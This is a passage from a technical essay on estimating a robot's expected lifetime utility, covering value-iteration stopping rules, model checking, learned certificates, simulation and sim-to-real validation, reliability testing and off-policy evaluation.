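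A relative tolerance doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a more reliable robot has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking each hour, so its utility is a million. If value iteration stops once the change is less than a millionth of the current value, it stops at about 500,000, half the true utility.

*Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) gives an example with only a few states in which the calculation stops with an error of 0.08, although the tolerance was 0.05. Baier, Klein and colleagues warn in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* that implementations of value iteration can give results wrong by several orders of magnitude. Until a few years before *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), nobody knew a stopping rule with a guarantee even for the simpler problem of calculating the probability of reaching a given state, and the available programs all relied on a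 rule that usually worked.

Haddad and Monmege gave such a rule in *Reachability in MDPs*. Their method, interval iteration, adds a second calculation that starts above the true value and comes down. The true value always lies between the two results, so the error can be no larger than the gap between them. Baier and colleagues extended the method to total rewards, for which the computer must first find an upper bound to start from.

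For the robot, the upper value can start at 2,000 because that satisfies the inequality for upper bounds. After 4,604 rounds, the lower value is about 990 and the upper value about 1,010, and the gap of about 20 shows that the computation isn't finished. If the computer continues until the gap is below 0.02 and takes the midpoint, the error is at most 0.01. This takes 11,508 rounds, about two and a half times as many as under the rule that stopped too early.

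A good guess can save many of these rounds. If the computer raises the 990 from round 4,604 by 2%, it gets about 1,010, and applying the inequality once confirms that this is an upper bound. *Optimistic Value Iteration* uses such guesses.

An upper bound can stay too high however many times it is recalculated. Suppose a robot can move freely between two rooms where it earns nothing, and can leave either room for a place where it will earn 50. If the upper bound for each room starts at 1,000, moving to the other room always appears to be worth 1,000, so neither bound ever falls. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) describes this problem. The remedy is to treat the two rooms as a single state whose value is that of its best exit, in this case 50.

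Rounding is another problem, because computers normally store numbers with a limited number of digits, and a tiny error can make a correct-looking V fail the inequality. When Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm, ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid ones. They got more valid certificates by always rounding lower values down and upper values up, and by moving V only part of the way to its new value in each iteration. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) instead verified an implementation that works with rounded numbers, in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*.

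Nobody has to trust the program that calculated a certificate, because a separate checker can verify the result. Chatterjee and colleagues wrote such a checker, which works with exact fractions, and proved it sound in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Checking the certificates also helped them find bugs in their own additions to Storm. They did not verify the step that turns a written description of the robot into a list of states, so an error there could still lead to a correct bound for the wrong model.

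### Cutting the horizon

Another way to limit the calculation is to ignore the distant future. Many methods in reinforcement learning multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. If no reward exceeds R, everything after the first H steps adds up to at most

γᴴR + γᴴ⁺¹R + γᴴ⁺²R + … = γᴴR/(1 − γ)

With H = 0, this is R/(1 − γ), the most that any behaviour could earn. To reduce the neglected part to 1% of that maximum, γᴴ has to be at most 0.01. This takes 459 steps if γ is 0.99 and 46,050 if γ is 0.9999. (If the behaviour earns far less than the maximum, an error of this size can be much more than 1% of its own value.)

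Discounting shortens the calculation but changes the quantity being calculated. With γ = 0.99, the result is the utility the robot would have if it also had a 1% chance of stopping for good after every step. The robot that earns 1 per hour has a utility of 1,000 but a discounted value of about 91.

This can reverse the order of two behaviours. In the first section, A earned 1 per hour for 2,000 hours and B earned 0.9 per hour for 10,000 hours. The table compares them under several hourly discount factors. The second column gives the horizon at which the neglected rewards fall to 1% of the maximum.

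| Discount factor | Horizon for 1% accuracy | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 459 hours | 100 | 90 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 hours | 865 | 900 |
| 0.9999 | 46,050 hours | 1,813 | 5,689 |
| No discount | 9,900 hours | 2,000 | 9,000 |

A appears better with a discount factor of 0.99. The calculation is accurate, but it has the same flaw as the 500-hour trial because it gives almost no weight to anything after the first few hundred hours. B appears better only if the factor is above about 0.9988. The horizon for 0.9999 is longer than the robot's life because the formula assumes that life is endless.

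Without a discount, a calculation that should cover 99% of a 10,000-hour life has to run for 9,900 steps. Each step is one round of value iteration, and a computer can complete 9,900 rounds for a small model in well under a second, whereas a trial would take 9,900 hours. There is therefore little reason to discount when the robot's maximum lifespan is known and the model is small.

If the lifespan has no fixed limit, the robot's chance of breaking can serve as the discount. The robot that breaks with probability 0.001 per hour has a 1% chance of still working after 4,603 hours, and if it is, it will gain another 1,000 in utility on average. Ignoring everything after that point therefore lowers the calculated expected utility by 10, or 1%. This cutoff works like the one for γ = 0.999, except that 0.999 is now the robot's actual probability of surviving each hour.

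### Model checking for robots

PRISM and Storm are probabilistic model checkers. They take a description of a system and a question about it, such as the probability of finishing a task or the expected reward before it ends, and calculate the answer across all possible runs in the model.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) models a robot that takes radiation samples. Its PRISM model has one part for the robot's mission and another for its safety controller. The robot visits four waypoints in order, using battery charge as it goes, and aborts the mission if the charge falls too low. If the radiation becomes critical, the robot stops and waits for someone to retrieve it. It can't leave this state by itself, so for the mission the state is much like death. The model's inputs include the probability that the robot enters a forbidden zone and the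 rate of radiation events. PRISM can calculate the consequences of these numbers but can't check whether they are right.

Such a calculation can also change the plan. The hospital robots in *QANAD* (2024) carry medicine along two possible routes, either of which may be blocked by a closed door. Judging by past deliveries, a single robot probably can't be reliable enough on either route, so the better plan is to send two robots with the same medicine along different routes. If each succeeded 90% of the time (an invented figure) and the routes failed independently, both robots would fail only 1% of the time. But if a fire alarm can close all the doors at once, the model has to include that, or the result will be too optimistic.

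According to *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), model checking has also clearly moved in recent years from checking given behaviours to finding new ones, which come with a guarantee about their probability of success in the model. The survey's examples include mobile robots in offices and care homes, and underwater vehicles that collect data from sensor networks.

The calculations can be fast. In *Probabilistic Motion Planning under Temporal Tasks and Soft Constraints* (2017), PRISM took 0.46, 0.38 and 6.4 seconds to establish that a robot could complete each of three tasks with probability 1. Chatterjee and colleagues tested speed more systematically, limiting each problem to 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory. Together, two methods solved and certified 396 of 447 problems. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, and those with more than 10 million usually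 exceeded the time limit. The separate checker took a few seconds for 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for a million.

Even a simple model can exceed ten million states. Suppose the gasoline robot can be in 100 places, its tank has 100 levels, and there are 20 depots, each either full or empty. The depots alone have about a million combinations, so the model has about 10 billion states. The designer can't leave the depots out of the model, because the robot's actions empty them.

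Simplifying the model takes skill, because a simpler model is easier to calculate but may leave out the event that ends the robot's life. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) reports that the PRISM model software generated from a description of a farm robot was larger than expected, which is usual for automatically generated models. The human, the robot and its detection system each act at their own pace, which was difficult to describe with the single clock that PRISM would need.

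These examples mostly concern the probability of success in single missions, which last a few hours at most. Calculating a lifetime total is no harder in principle, but the designer would need to know how the probabilities change as the robot ages, and errors that hardly matter in one mission can add up. If the true probability of breaking is 0.0002 per hour and the model uses 0.0001, the prediction for a ten-hour mission is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the predicted lifetime is 10,000 hours instead of 5,000.

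### Certificates learned by neural networks

A model with continuous positions and speeds has too many states for a table of values, so the certificate has to be a formula. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly used neural networks to represent this formula. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) gives an overview of this approach. Researchers usually call V a supermartingale, the term in probability theory for a quantity that is never expected to increase from one step to the next.

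One program trains a network to satisfy the inequality at many sample states. A second program then tries to prove that the inequality holds at every state in the region, and any state where it fails becomes a new training example. The training process needs no guarantees, because the validity of the bound depends only on the final check.

The second program can't test infinitely many states one by one. It can instead test a grid of points and require the inequality to hold by some margin at each one. If the gap between the two sides can't shrink by more than that margin between a grid point and the states around it, the inequality holds at those states too. But the number of points grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With 100 points along each dimension and a million tests per second, checking a system with two dimensions takes a hundredth of a second, and checking one with four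 takes 100 seconds. Checking one with six, such as two coordinates, direction, speed, battery charge and wear, takes more than 11 days. A finer grid or a more complicated network would take longer.

Training the network is also difficult. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) write in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that existing methods for finding certificates don't scale well to large or continuous systems. They propose getting the certificate from ordinary reinforcement learning, which already estimates the discounted value of a behaviour. They prove that, with suitable rewards and under certain conditions, this value can be turned into a certificate that the robot will meet a requirement with probability 1.

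Suppose a robot has to reach its charging dock, gets there with probability ½ in each step, and then stays. It earns 1 for every step at the dock, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The discounted value is 10 at the dock and about 8.18 anywhere else. Abate and colleagues subtract the value from the maximum, 1/(1 − γ) = 10, to get W, which is 0 at the dock and 1.82 elsewhere. Until the robot reaches the dock, W falls by an average of 0.91 per step. W can't fall below 0, so the robot must reach the dock, and on average it needs at most 1.82/0.91 = 2 steps.

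Discounting does no harm here, because the number 8.18 is used only to prove that the robot will reach the dock. Abate and colleagues tested the idea on a robot moving at random through a small grid, where they could calculate the values exactly and confirm the results with PRISM. They suggest that the idea could extend to large and continuous systems, where the values would be estimates and the check might fail.

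A requirement with probability 1 is also too strict for a robot that can break. If the robot has a small chance of breaking down every hour, it can't be certain to keep returning to its dock for ever. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) and *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) address requirements that hold only with some probability. Their results, like the table of values in a small model, are only as reliable as the probabilities in the model. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) therefore addresses the further task of monitoring a certificate while the system is running.

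## Estimates from simulated lives and from many copies

The gasoline robot's model in the previous section had about 10 billion states, too many for a table of values. A computer can still use such a model to simulate a life. It starts in the robot's present state, draws each next state at random according to the model's probabilities, and adds up the rewards until the simulated robot stops working. The average total over many simulated lives estimates the behaviour's lifetime utility.

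Within the model, simulating many lives avoids all four obstacles from the first section. A simulated life can take a fraction of a second, every behaviour starts from the same state, averaging over many lives reduces the effect of chance, and the result is available before the real robot has to choose. The estimate's accuracy depends on the number of simulated lives and on how closely the model matches the world.

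### How many lives to simulate

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a number of lives that is always enough, provided that the lives are independent and their totals lie within a known range. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, state it in a convenient form. With probability at least 1 − α, the average of t lives differs from the true mean by no more than a fraction γ of the range, where

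γ = √( ln(2/α) / (2t) )

For an error of 1% and a confidence of 95%, t is ln 40 / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,450 lives. Neither the length of a life nor the number of states appears in the formula. A computer running a million steps per second can simulate that many lives of 10,000 steps each in about three minutes.

Comparing behaviours with similar mean totals takes more lives. In the first section, a behaviour that crossed thin ice had a mean of 8,910 and a safe one always earned 9,000. Since the risky behaviour's totals range from 0 to 9,900, estimating its mean to within 90 takes about 22,300 lives by this formula, and halving that margin takes four times as many. The 1,089 lives in the first section only reduced the standard error to 90, which is a much weaker requirement.

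The formula allows for the most variable totals possible. If the standard deviation is only 5% of the range, a related bound that uses the observed variation needs fewer than 2,000 lives for an error of 1%. To estimate 1,000 behaviours all to within 1%, with 95% confidence in the whole set, the computer must simulate about 53,000 lives per behaviour, less than three times as many as for a single behaviour.

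### How errors in the model add up

Simulating more lives brings the average closer to the robot's utility in the model, which may differ from its utility in the world. Let ε be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. If the robot breaks with probability 0.0011 per hour and the model uses 0.001, ε is 0.0001. Suppose that the model's rewards are correct and that each lies between 0 and R.

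1. Picture a real life and a simulated one that start in the same state and share their random draws as far as possible. In each step, they part with a probability of at most ε.
2. After t steps, they have parted with a probability of at most εt.
3. Once they have parted, their rewards can differ by up to R in every step. The expected difference after t steps is therefore at most εtR per step.
4. Over T steps, this adds up to ε(0 + 1 + … + (T − 1))R, or about εT²R/2.

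If R is 1 and T is 10,000, utility can shift by up to 50 when ε is 0.000001, and by up to 5,000 when ε is 0.0001. Doubling the length of the robot's life can quadruple this error. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that errors in the rewards are less serious, because their effect on utility grows only in proportion to T.

The second step overstates the danger, because two lives that have already parted can't part again. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) accounts for this. When the rewards are right, its bound is R × [T − (1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ)/ε], which gives 49.8 for the smaller ε and 3,679 for the larger. With ε at 0.001, this bound is 9,000, while the simple formula gives 50,000, five times the most the robot could earn.

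Lobel and Parr also prove that no smaller bound holds in general. Their example compares a robot that never breaks with one that breaks permanently with probability ε in each step. A designer could easily make a similar mistake by simulating the first robot when the real one is the second. If ε is 0.0001 and a working robot earns a reward of 1 per hour, the simulator predicts a total of 10,000 over 10,000 hours, but the real robot earns 6,321 on average. Over the first 500 hours, the prediction is only about 12 too high, so a short comparison with reality would probably not expose the mistake.

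When two behaviours are compared and each estimate is within e of the truth, the behaviour with the higher estimate is certain to be better only if the true values differ by more than 2e. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves this for any choice that a program makes by simulating its options. Even with ε at 0.000001, the guarantee is therefore too weak to separate the safe behaviour's 9,000 from the risky one's 8,910, however many lives the computer simulates.

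These are worst cases, and the errors in the estimates for two behaviours may partly cancel when the behaviours are compared. If a simulator makes every surface too slippery, its estimates could be wrong for both behaviours but still rank them correctly.

### Checking simulators against real robots

Nobody knows ε for the simulator of a real robot, so researchers compare simulated trials with real ones. Real trials are slow, and a few of them establish little. According to *Physical AI* (2026), 20 successes in 20 trials show only that a robot's success rate is above 83.2%, with 95% confidence. Distinguishing a success rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7 takes about 356 trials of each behaviour.

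*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) uses a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. It pairs each real trial with a simulation of the same object in the same position. Suppose the average score in simulation is 0.70, and real scores in the paired trials are on average 0.08 lower than simulated ones. The corrected estimate is then 0.62. The correction is right on average however biased the simulator is, but it is less precise when the gap between real and simulated scores varies more from pair to pair.

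Their robot arm had to pick up an object, often a toy kitchen item, and put it on a plate or in a box. To test one control program, they used 60 real objects, each from five starting positions, and up to 700 further objects that existed only in simulation. The real and simulated scores for the same objects had a correlation of 0.72. The simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved about a quarter of the real trials. For a second program, with 60 pairs and over 2,100 extra simulations, the correlation was 0.59 and the simulations saved about a fifth of the real trials. When they left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations saved no real trials. Extra simulations also could not make up for a lack of real trials, since even 50,000 of them did not narrow the interval beyond a limit set by the 60 pairs.

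Driving simulators can do much better. *Sim2Val* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.995 in one case, for the closest distance to other traffic at intersections. In that case, 138 paired samples and 781 simulated ones gave an interval as narrow as 807 real samples did. But the statistical method has no guarantee for small samples. In tests by Badithela and colleagues, intervals from a method of this kind sometimes contained the true value less often as the number of simulations grew.

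Chen and Weng's method doesn't need pairs. It treats every possible success rate as a claim to bet against, starting with a wealth of 1. For example, a bet against the claim that the robot succeeds 90% of the time could multiply the wealth by 4.6 after a failure and by 0.6 after a success. If the claim is true, the expected factor is 0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1, so the wealth doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the robot fails its first two trials, the wealth rises to 21.2, which rules the claim out. The success rates that are not ruled out form the confidence interval.

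The simulators only help to choose how much to bet, and the real trials determine the outcomes of the bets. A bad simulator leads to poor bets, which widen the interval but can't make it invalid. This helps when nobody knows how good the simulator is.

Chen and Weng's intervals were 51.6% narrower on average than those of the methods they were compared with, across artificial data and data from a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a wheeled robot with an arm. With 30 real trials or fewer, Chen and Weng's intervals were about 32% narrower.

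Simulators are often better at ranking behaviours than at predicting their success rates. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested five control programs on a cheap 3D-printed arm and in a simulation of it, using the same 45 arrangements of household objects. None of the five had trained on real data from that arm.

| Control program | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
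| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 of 45 | 29 of 45 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 | 11 of 45 |
| π0.5 | 22 of 45 | 8 of 45 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 of 45 | 7 of 45 |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but simulation overstated success by 9 to 31 percentage points. One cause was a plastic bin that was far lighter in reality than in simulation, so the real arm easily knocked it out of place. Hickok suggests reading simulated success rates as upper bounds, but this doesn't always hold. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one program stacked dishes in 100% of real trials and only 34% of simulated ones.

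Other comparisons show closer agreement. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 and an average error of 0.04 across 22 combinations of robot and task. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physics simulator with a neural network that predicts what the robot will see, and reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world ranking of eight programs. But good agreement in one setting may not carry over to another. Hickok cites a later retest in which the ranking from SIMPLER, an established simulator, agreed only weakly with new trials on real robots.

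None of this comes near a lifetime, since Hickok's trials last at most 30 or 75 seconds and a life of 10,000 hours has room for 1.2 million tasks of 30 seconds. If every task began afresh, as each letter does in Russell and Subramanian's sorting machine, an error of 0.04 in the average score would still be 0.04 after a million tasks. In a real life, a bin the robot has knocked over or motors it has worn down affect later tasks, so errors can build up as in the derivation above. Simulating such a life in detail is also slow, because Hickok's simulator calculates the physics 240 times per simulated second, or 8.6 billion times for 10,000 hours.

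### Copies and the rule of three

A manufacturer with many identical robots can do without a model by testing a behaviour on some of them for their whole lives and using the results for the rest. Hoeffding's inequality applies to these lives too, although few manufacturers could spare 18,450 robots.

The copies may not be independent, as the estimate requires. A thousand gasoline robots in the same region would drain one another's depots, so each would do worse than a robot on its own. A thousand robots that cross a frozen lake in the same mild winter provide evidence about only that winter.

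If only the failure rate matters, a record with no failures gives a simple upper limit on that rate. Suppose the robot has the same small probability p of failing in each hour of operation, independently of all other hours. The probability of n hours without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability is only 5%. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives p = ln 20 / n, or about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single failure during the n hours raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

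If a hundred robots each run for 300 hours without failing, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.0001 per hour. At that rate, only 37% of robots would survive for 10,000 hours. To show that 99% would, the manufacturer needs about 3 million hours without a failure, or roughly 300 lifetimes.

Validating a simulator by watching robots is hard. To keep the error over a 10,000-hour life below 1% of the largest possible total, ε has to be at most about 0.000002. If the concern is a breakdown that the simulator leaves out, then by the same rule, ruling out a breakdown rate above ε takes 1.5 million hours of observation without such a breakdown, or 150 lifetimes.

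### Very low failure rates

Testing takes impractically long for systems that must almost never fail. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software with a permitted failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. One machine would need about 340,000 years, and 10,000 machines running in parallel would need about 34 years.

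Butler and Finelli also rejected the popular workaround of running several separately written programs and letting them vote. If three programs fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, the probability that at least two fail in the same hour is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. But different programmers may make the same mistakes, and nobody can show by testing that failures are independent at such low rates.

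Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise describe strict limits on what anyone can validate. A Bayesian calculation shows that a failure-free record is weak evidence of future reliability. Suppose an engineer initially considers all failure rates equally plausible and then observes n hours without a failure. The probability of another m hours without a failure is n/(n + m). After 10,000 failure-free hours, the engineer should give the system only a 50% chance of another 10,000.

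Testing self-driving cars is a less extreme version of the problem. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The paper concluded that existing fleets would take tens or even hundreds of years to drive far enough, so test drives alone could not provide the evidence before the cars went on sale.

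Waymo, a robotaxi company, has since driven about the smaller of these distances with paying passengers. It reports over 270 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026. It also reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. These two figures imply about 185 such crashes instead of roughly 1,030. Waymo publishes 95% intervals for its crash rates per million miles. Chance alone gives a count of 185 a 95% interval of about 159 to 214, or a reduction of 79% to 85% if the human benchmark is exact.

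Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or worse, but this figure is based on far fewer crashes. One edition of Waymo's data page gives a rounded rate of 0.01 per million miles, which would be about three crashes in 270 million miles. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8. The evidence about injuries in general is therefore much firmer than the evidence about the worst crashes. The data also took years to collect, and software that no car runs any more may have driven the early miles.

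### Faults that appear late

The rule of three assumes that a robot is as likely to fail in an early hour of its life as in a late one. Suppose every robot has a fault that stops it at hour 8,000, and 10,000 new robots run for one hour each without failing. The rule puts the failure rate below 0.0003 per hour, which implies that at least 5% of robots would survive for 10,000 hours. Testing a million new robots in the same way would raise that figure to 97%, even though none would survive that long.

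One robot that runs for 8,000 hours would reveal this fault. A manufacturer can therefore learn more about ageing by starting a few robots well ahead of the rest than by starting many together. It can use what happens to the older robots to help the younger ones, but it has no such evidence to help the oldest. Simulated lives can reveal the fault only if the designer has put the fault, or the process that causes it, into the model.

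Accelerated testing can help when engineers know what causes the ageing. If a joint wears out after 800,000 movements and moves 100 times per hour in normal use, it lasts 8,000 hours. A test rig that moves it 2,000 times per hour wears it out in 400 hours. This works if wear depends on the number of movements and not on, say, rust that forms between them.

Heat can speed up chemical ageing in a similar way. Engineers often estimate the speed-up with the Arrhenius formula, which depends on the reaction's activation energy. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, raising the temperature from 25°C to 85°C makes a reaction about 96 times as fast, so 100 hours in an oven correspond to about 9,600 hours of use. With 0.5 electronvolts, the factor is only 26, and the same test covers about 2,600 hours, too few to reveal the fault. A test at a single temperature does not measure the activation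 energy, so the estimate depends on a value obtained elsewhere. The heat may also cause faults that would never occur in normal use.

Some software faults are easier to trigger. If a counter overflows at hour 8,000, a tester who thinks to try it can set the counter to hour 7,999 and wait an hour. But if the robot fails at hour 8,000 because it has gradually emptied every depot within range, heating it or speeding up its clock won't make the failure happen sooner. The tester would have to recreate the changes that 8,000 hours of the robot's own behaviour had made to its surroundings.

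## Estimates from records of other behaviour

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one behaviour from data gathered under another. For example, a manufacturer may already have logs covering the whole lives of hundreds of robots that used an old behaviour. Those robots will sometimes have done what a new behaviour would have done, and the logs record what happened next. The manufacturer can use these records to estimate the new behaviour's value without using up any more of a robot's life.

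*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes two families of methods. One fits a model to the logs and evaluates the new behaviour in that model, but the errors are hard to quantify when the model has to generalise to situations the logs don't contain. The other, importance sampling, needs no model of the world.

### Weighting recorded lives

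Importance sampling requires that the recorded robots chose their actions partly at random, with probabilities that the evaluator knows. Let π₀(a|s) be the probability that the old behaviour takes action a in state s, and π₁(a|s) the same for the new behaviour. Under the old behaviour, the probability of a particular life is

P₀(life) = P(s₁) · π₀(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁, a₁) · π₀(a₂|s₂) · …

Under the new behaviour, π₁ replaces π₀ and everything else stays the same. The world's probabilities therefore cancel in the ratio of the two:

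ρ = P₁(life) / P₀(life) = [π₁(a₁|s₁) / π₀(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π₁(a_T|s_T) / π₀(a_T|s_T)]

The evaluator multiplies each recorded life's total reward by its ρ and averages the results. A life appears in the logs with probability P₀, and P₀ × ρ = P₁, so the expected value of this average equals the expected total reward under the new behaviour.

For example, suppose each robot decides once in its life whether to take the shortcut over thin ice. Robots take it with probability 0.2 under the old behaviour and always take it under the new one, so ρ is 5 for robots that crossed and 0 for the rest. If 20 of 100 recorded robots crossed, and 18 of those earned 9,900 while the other two fell in and earned nothing, the estimate is 5 × 18 × 9,900 / 100 = 8,910. This is the true mean from the first section, and no robot had to adopt the new behaviour. But the method can't be used if robots never cross the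 ice under the old behaviour, because the logs then contain no information about crossing.

### Longer lives need far more data

A robot that makes many decisions is much harder to evaluate. Suppose the new behaviour prescribes one action at each step, and the old behaviour takes that action with probability 0.9. A log of 100 steps matches the new behaviour at every step with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 37,600. A log that matches gets a weight of about 37,600, and every other log gets 0. With 10,000 logs, there is a 77% chance that none matches and the estimate is 0, however good the new behaviour is. If exactly one matches, the estimate is almost four times that robot's total utility. For a log of 1,000 steps, the probability of a match is about 1 in 6 × 10⁴⁵.

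One refinement is to weight each reward only by the choices made before it, since later choices can't affect it. About 35% of the logs match the robot's behaviour for the first ten steps, so early rewards are easy to estimate. Estimating late rewards still requires logs that match for almost their whole length, and those rewards count in full towards lifetime utility.

The method can work over a long life if the two behaviours are nearly the same. If they agree with probability 0.9999 at each step, they agree for all 10,000 steps in 37% of logs. A manufacturer could use the method to evaluate a small change that affects about one decision per life, but not a new way of working.

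Jiang and Li reduce the variance by combining the two families. Their doubly robust method starts with a model's prediction and uses the weighted logs only to correct it. Without discounting, the estimate from a given step onwards is

V̂(s) + ρ_t × [r + (estimate from the next step) − Q̂(s, a)]

Here V̂(s) is the model's prediction for the state, Q̂(s, a) is its prediction for the action the robot took, and ρ_t is the weight for that one step. A good model usually keeps the bracket small, so a large weight distorts the estimate less. The estimate is still right on average if the model is bad.

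Jiang and Li tested the new method on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. With 5,000 recorded runs, the method did better than importance sampling. The problem typically takes 400 steps, which they thought could be too many for importance sampling, so they made each action last four steps and the runs had only 100.

Even a perfect model doesn't remove the effect of chance in the world. Jiang and Li prove a limit for estimators that are right on average and don't assume that different histories can lead to the same state. The variance per log is at least

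Σ_t E[ ρ²₁:ₜ₋₁ · Var_t(V(s_t)) ]

where ρ₁:ₜ₋₁ is the weight of the choices before step t, and Var_t(V(s_t)) is the variance that the world's response at step t adds to the robot's prospects. Suppose the robot with 90% agreement either succeeds or fails, with equal chances, and this depends only on luck after its hundredth action. The average of ρ² is then about 37,600, so the variance is at least a quarter of that, or 9,400. Estimating the success rate with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 3.8 million logs. It would take only 100 lives under the new behaviour itself.

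Accepting some bias in the estimator doesn't solve the problem in general. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work proving that, in the worst case, the mean squared error of any estimator depends exponentially on the horizon.

### Weighting states instead of histories

If two robots are in the same place with the same fuel and wear, their prospects don't depend on how they got there. Jiang and Li show that the limit is lower when different histories can lead to the same state. It then depends on how often each behaviour reaches a state and takes an action there, rather than on how likely each is to produce the whole history.

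Liu and colleagues turned this idea into a method for lives without an end. They weight each recorded step by

w(s) × π₁(a|s) / π₀(a|s), with w(s) = d₁(s) / d₀(s)

where d₀(s) and d₁(s) are the long-run shares of time that the two behaviours spend in state s. Their example is a circle of states. An agent earns 1 for each clockwise move and 0 for each move the other way. If the old behaviour moves clockwise with probability 0.6 and the new one with probability 0.4, the variance of the history weights reaches about 5 million after 100 steps. But both behaviours spend equal time in every state, so w is 1 everywhere. Each clockwise step gets a weight of 0.4/0.6, and the estimated average reward is 0.6 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.4, which is correct for a life of any length.

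The weight w is usually unknown, and the evaluator has no data from the new behaviour. Liu and colleagues find w from a balance condition. At each state, w must equal the average, over recorded arrivals there, of w at the previous state times the ratio of the action's probability under the new behaviour to its probability under the old. For example, a robot chooses each hour between working in a yard and in a warehouse. The old behaviour picks each half the time, while the new one picks the yard 80% of the time. The correct weights are 1.6 for the yard and 0.4 for the warehouse. Recorded arrivals in the yard come equally often from both places, so the condition gives (1.6 + 0.4)/2 × 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which matches the yard's weight. For large problems, a neural network represents w and is trained to reduce violations of the condition.

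In a simulated taxi problem with 2,000 states, Liu and colleagues' method estimated the utility of a new behaviour from records of an old one almost as accurately as if it had used data from the new behaviour. The old behaviour came partly from an earlier stage of the same training, so the two may not have differed much. Liu and colleagues also tested the method on 150 runs of 1,000 steps with a pendulum and 250 runs of 400 steps with simulated traffic lights, and it was generally more accurate than importance sampling.

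The method works only if the robot observes its full state and the logs cover every state that the new behaviour visits. For average reward, it also assumes that the new behaviour settles into a single long-run pattern. A mortal robot's long-run pattern is being dead, so its average reward is 0 under every behaviour. To estimate a finite total, the evaluator needs separate weights for each age, and the logs must cover the states that the new behaviour reaches at each age.

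Behaviour A from the first section earned 1 per hour by working in a way that ruined the gearbox after 2,000 hours. Suppose the recorded robots worked this way in a random 10% of their hours. In 10,000 hours, each would do so for about 1,000 hours, and practically none would reach 2,000. If the logs include gearbox wear, the evaluator can see that they contain no data on heavily worn gearboxes. If the logs omit wear, all the robots appear to be in the same state and every hour of A's way of working appears to earn 1, so the estimate for A is 10,000 instead of the true total of 2,000.

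### When part of the state is hidden

The evaluator could treat the robot's whole history as its state, since the history contains everything the robot has observed about its wear. But as Zhang and Jiang (2025) point out in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, the weight then covers the entire sequence of actions and observations, and it again grows exponentially with the horizon.

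Zhang and Jiang looked for conditions under which the amount of data needed grows only polynomially. The logs must cover the hidden states, and observations must give some information about those states. The evaluator can then choose, from a given set of models, the one that makes the logs most likely. Zhang and Jiang proved that this works if each observation is informative enough, or if information about the hidden state emerges only over many steps but the recorded robots chose their actions without using memory. They left open the case in which those robots did use memory, and conjectured that it was intractable.

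*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) proves this for one standard definition of how informative the observations are. In the proof, an agent moves along a corridor with two lanes that look identical. At each step it can stay in its lane or go through a gate that puts it in a particular lane. At the end it earns 1 with probability 1/4 in one lane and 3/4 in the other. The evaluator knows everything except which lane the agent enters if it passes no gate at the first step. The new behaviour never uses a gate, so its value is either 1/4 or 3/4.

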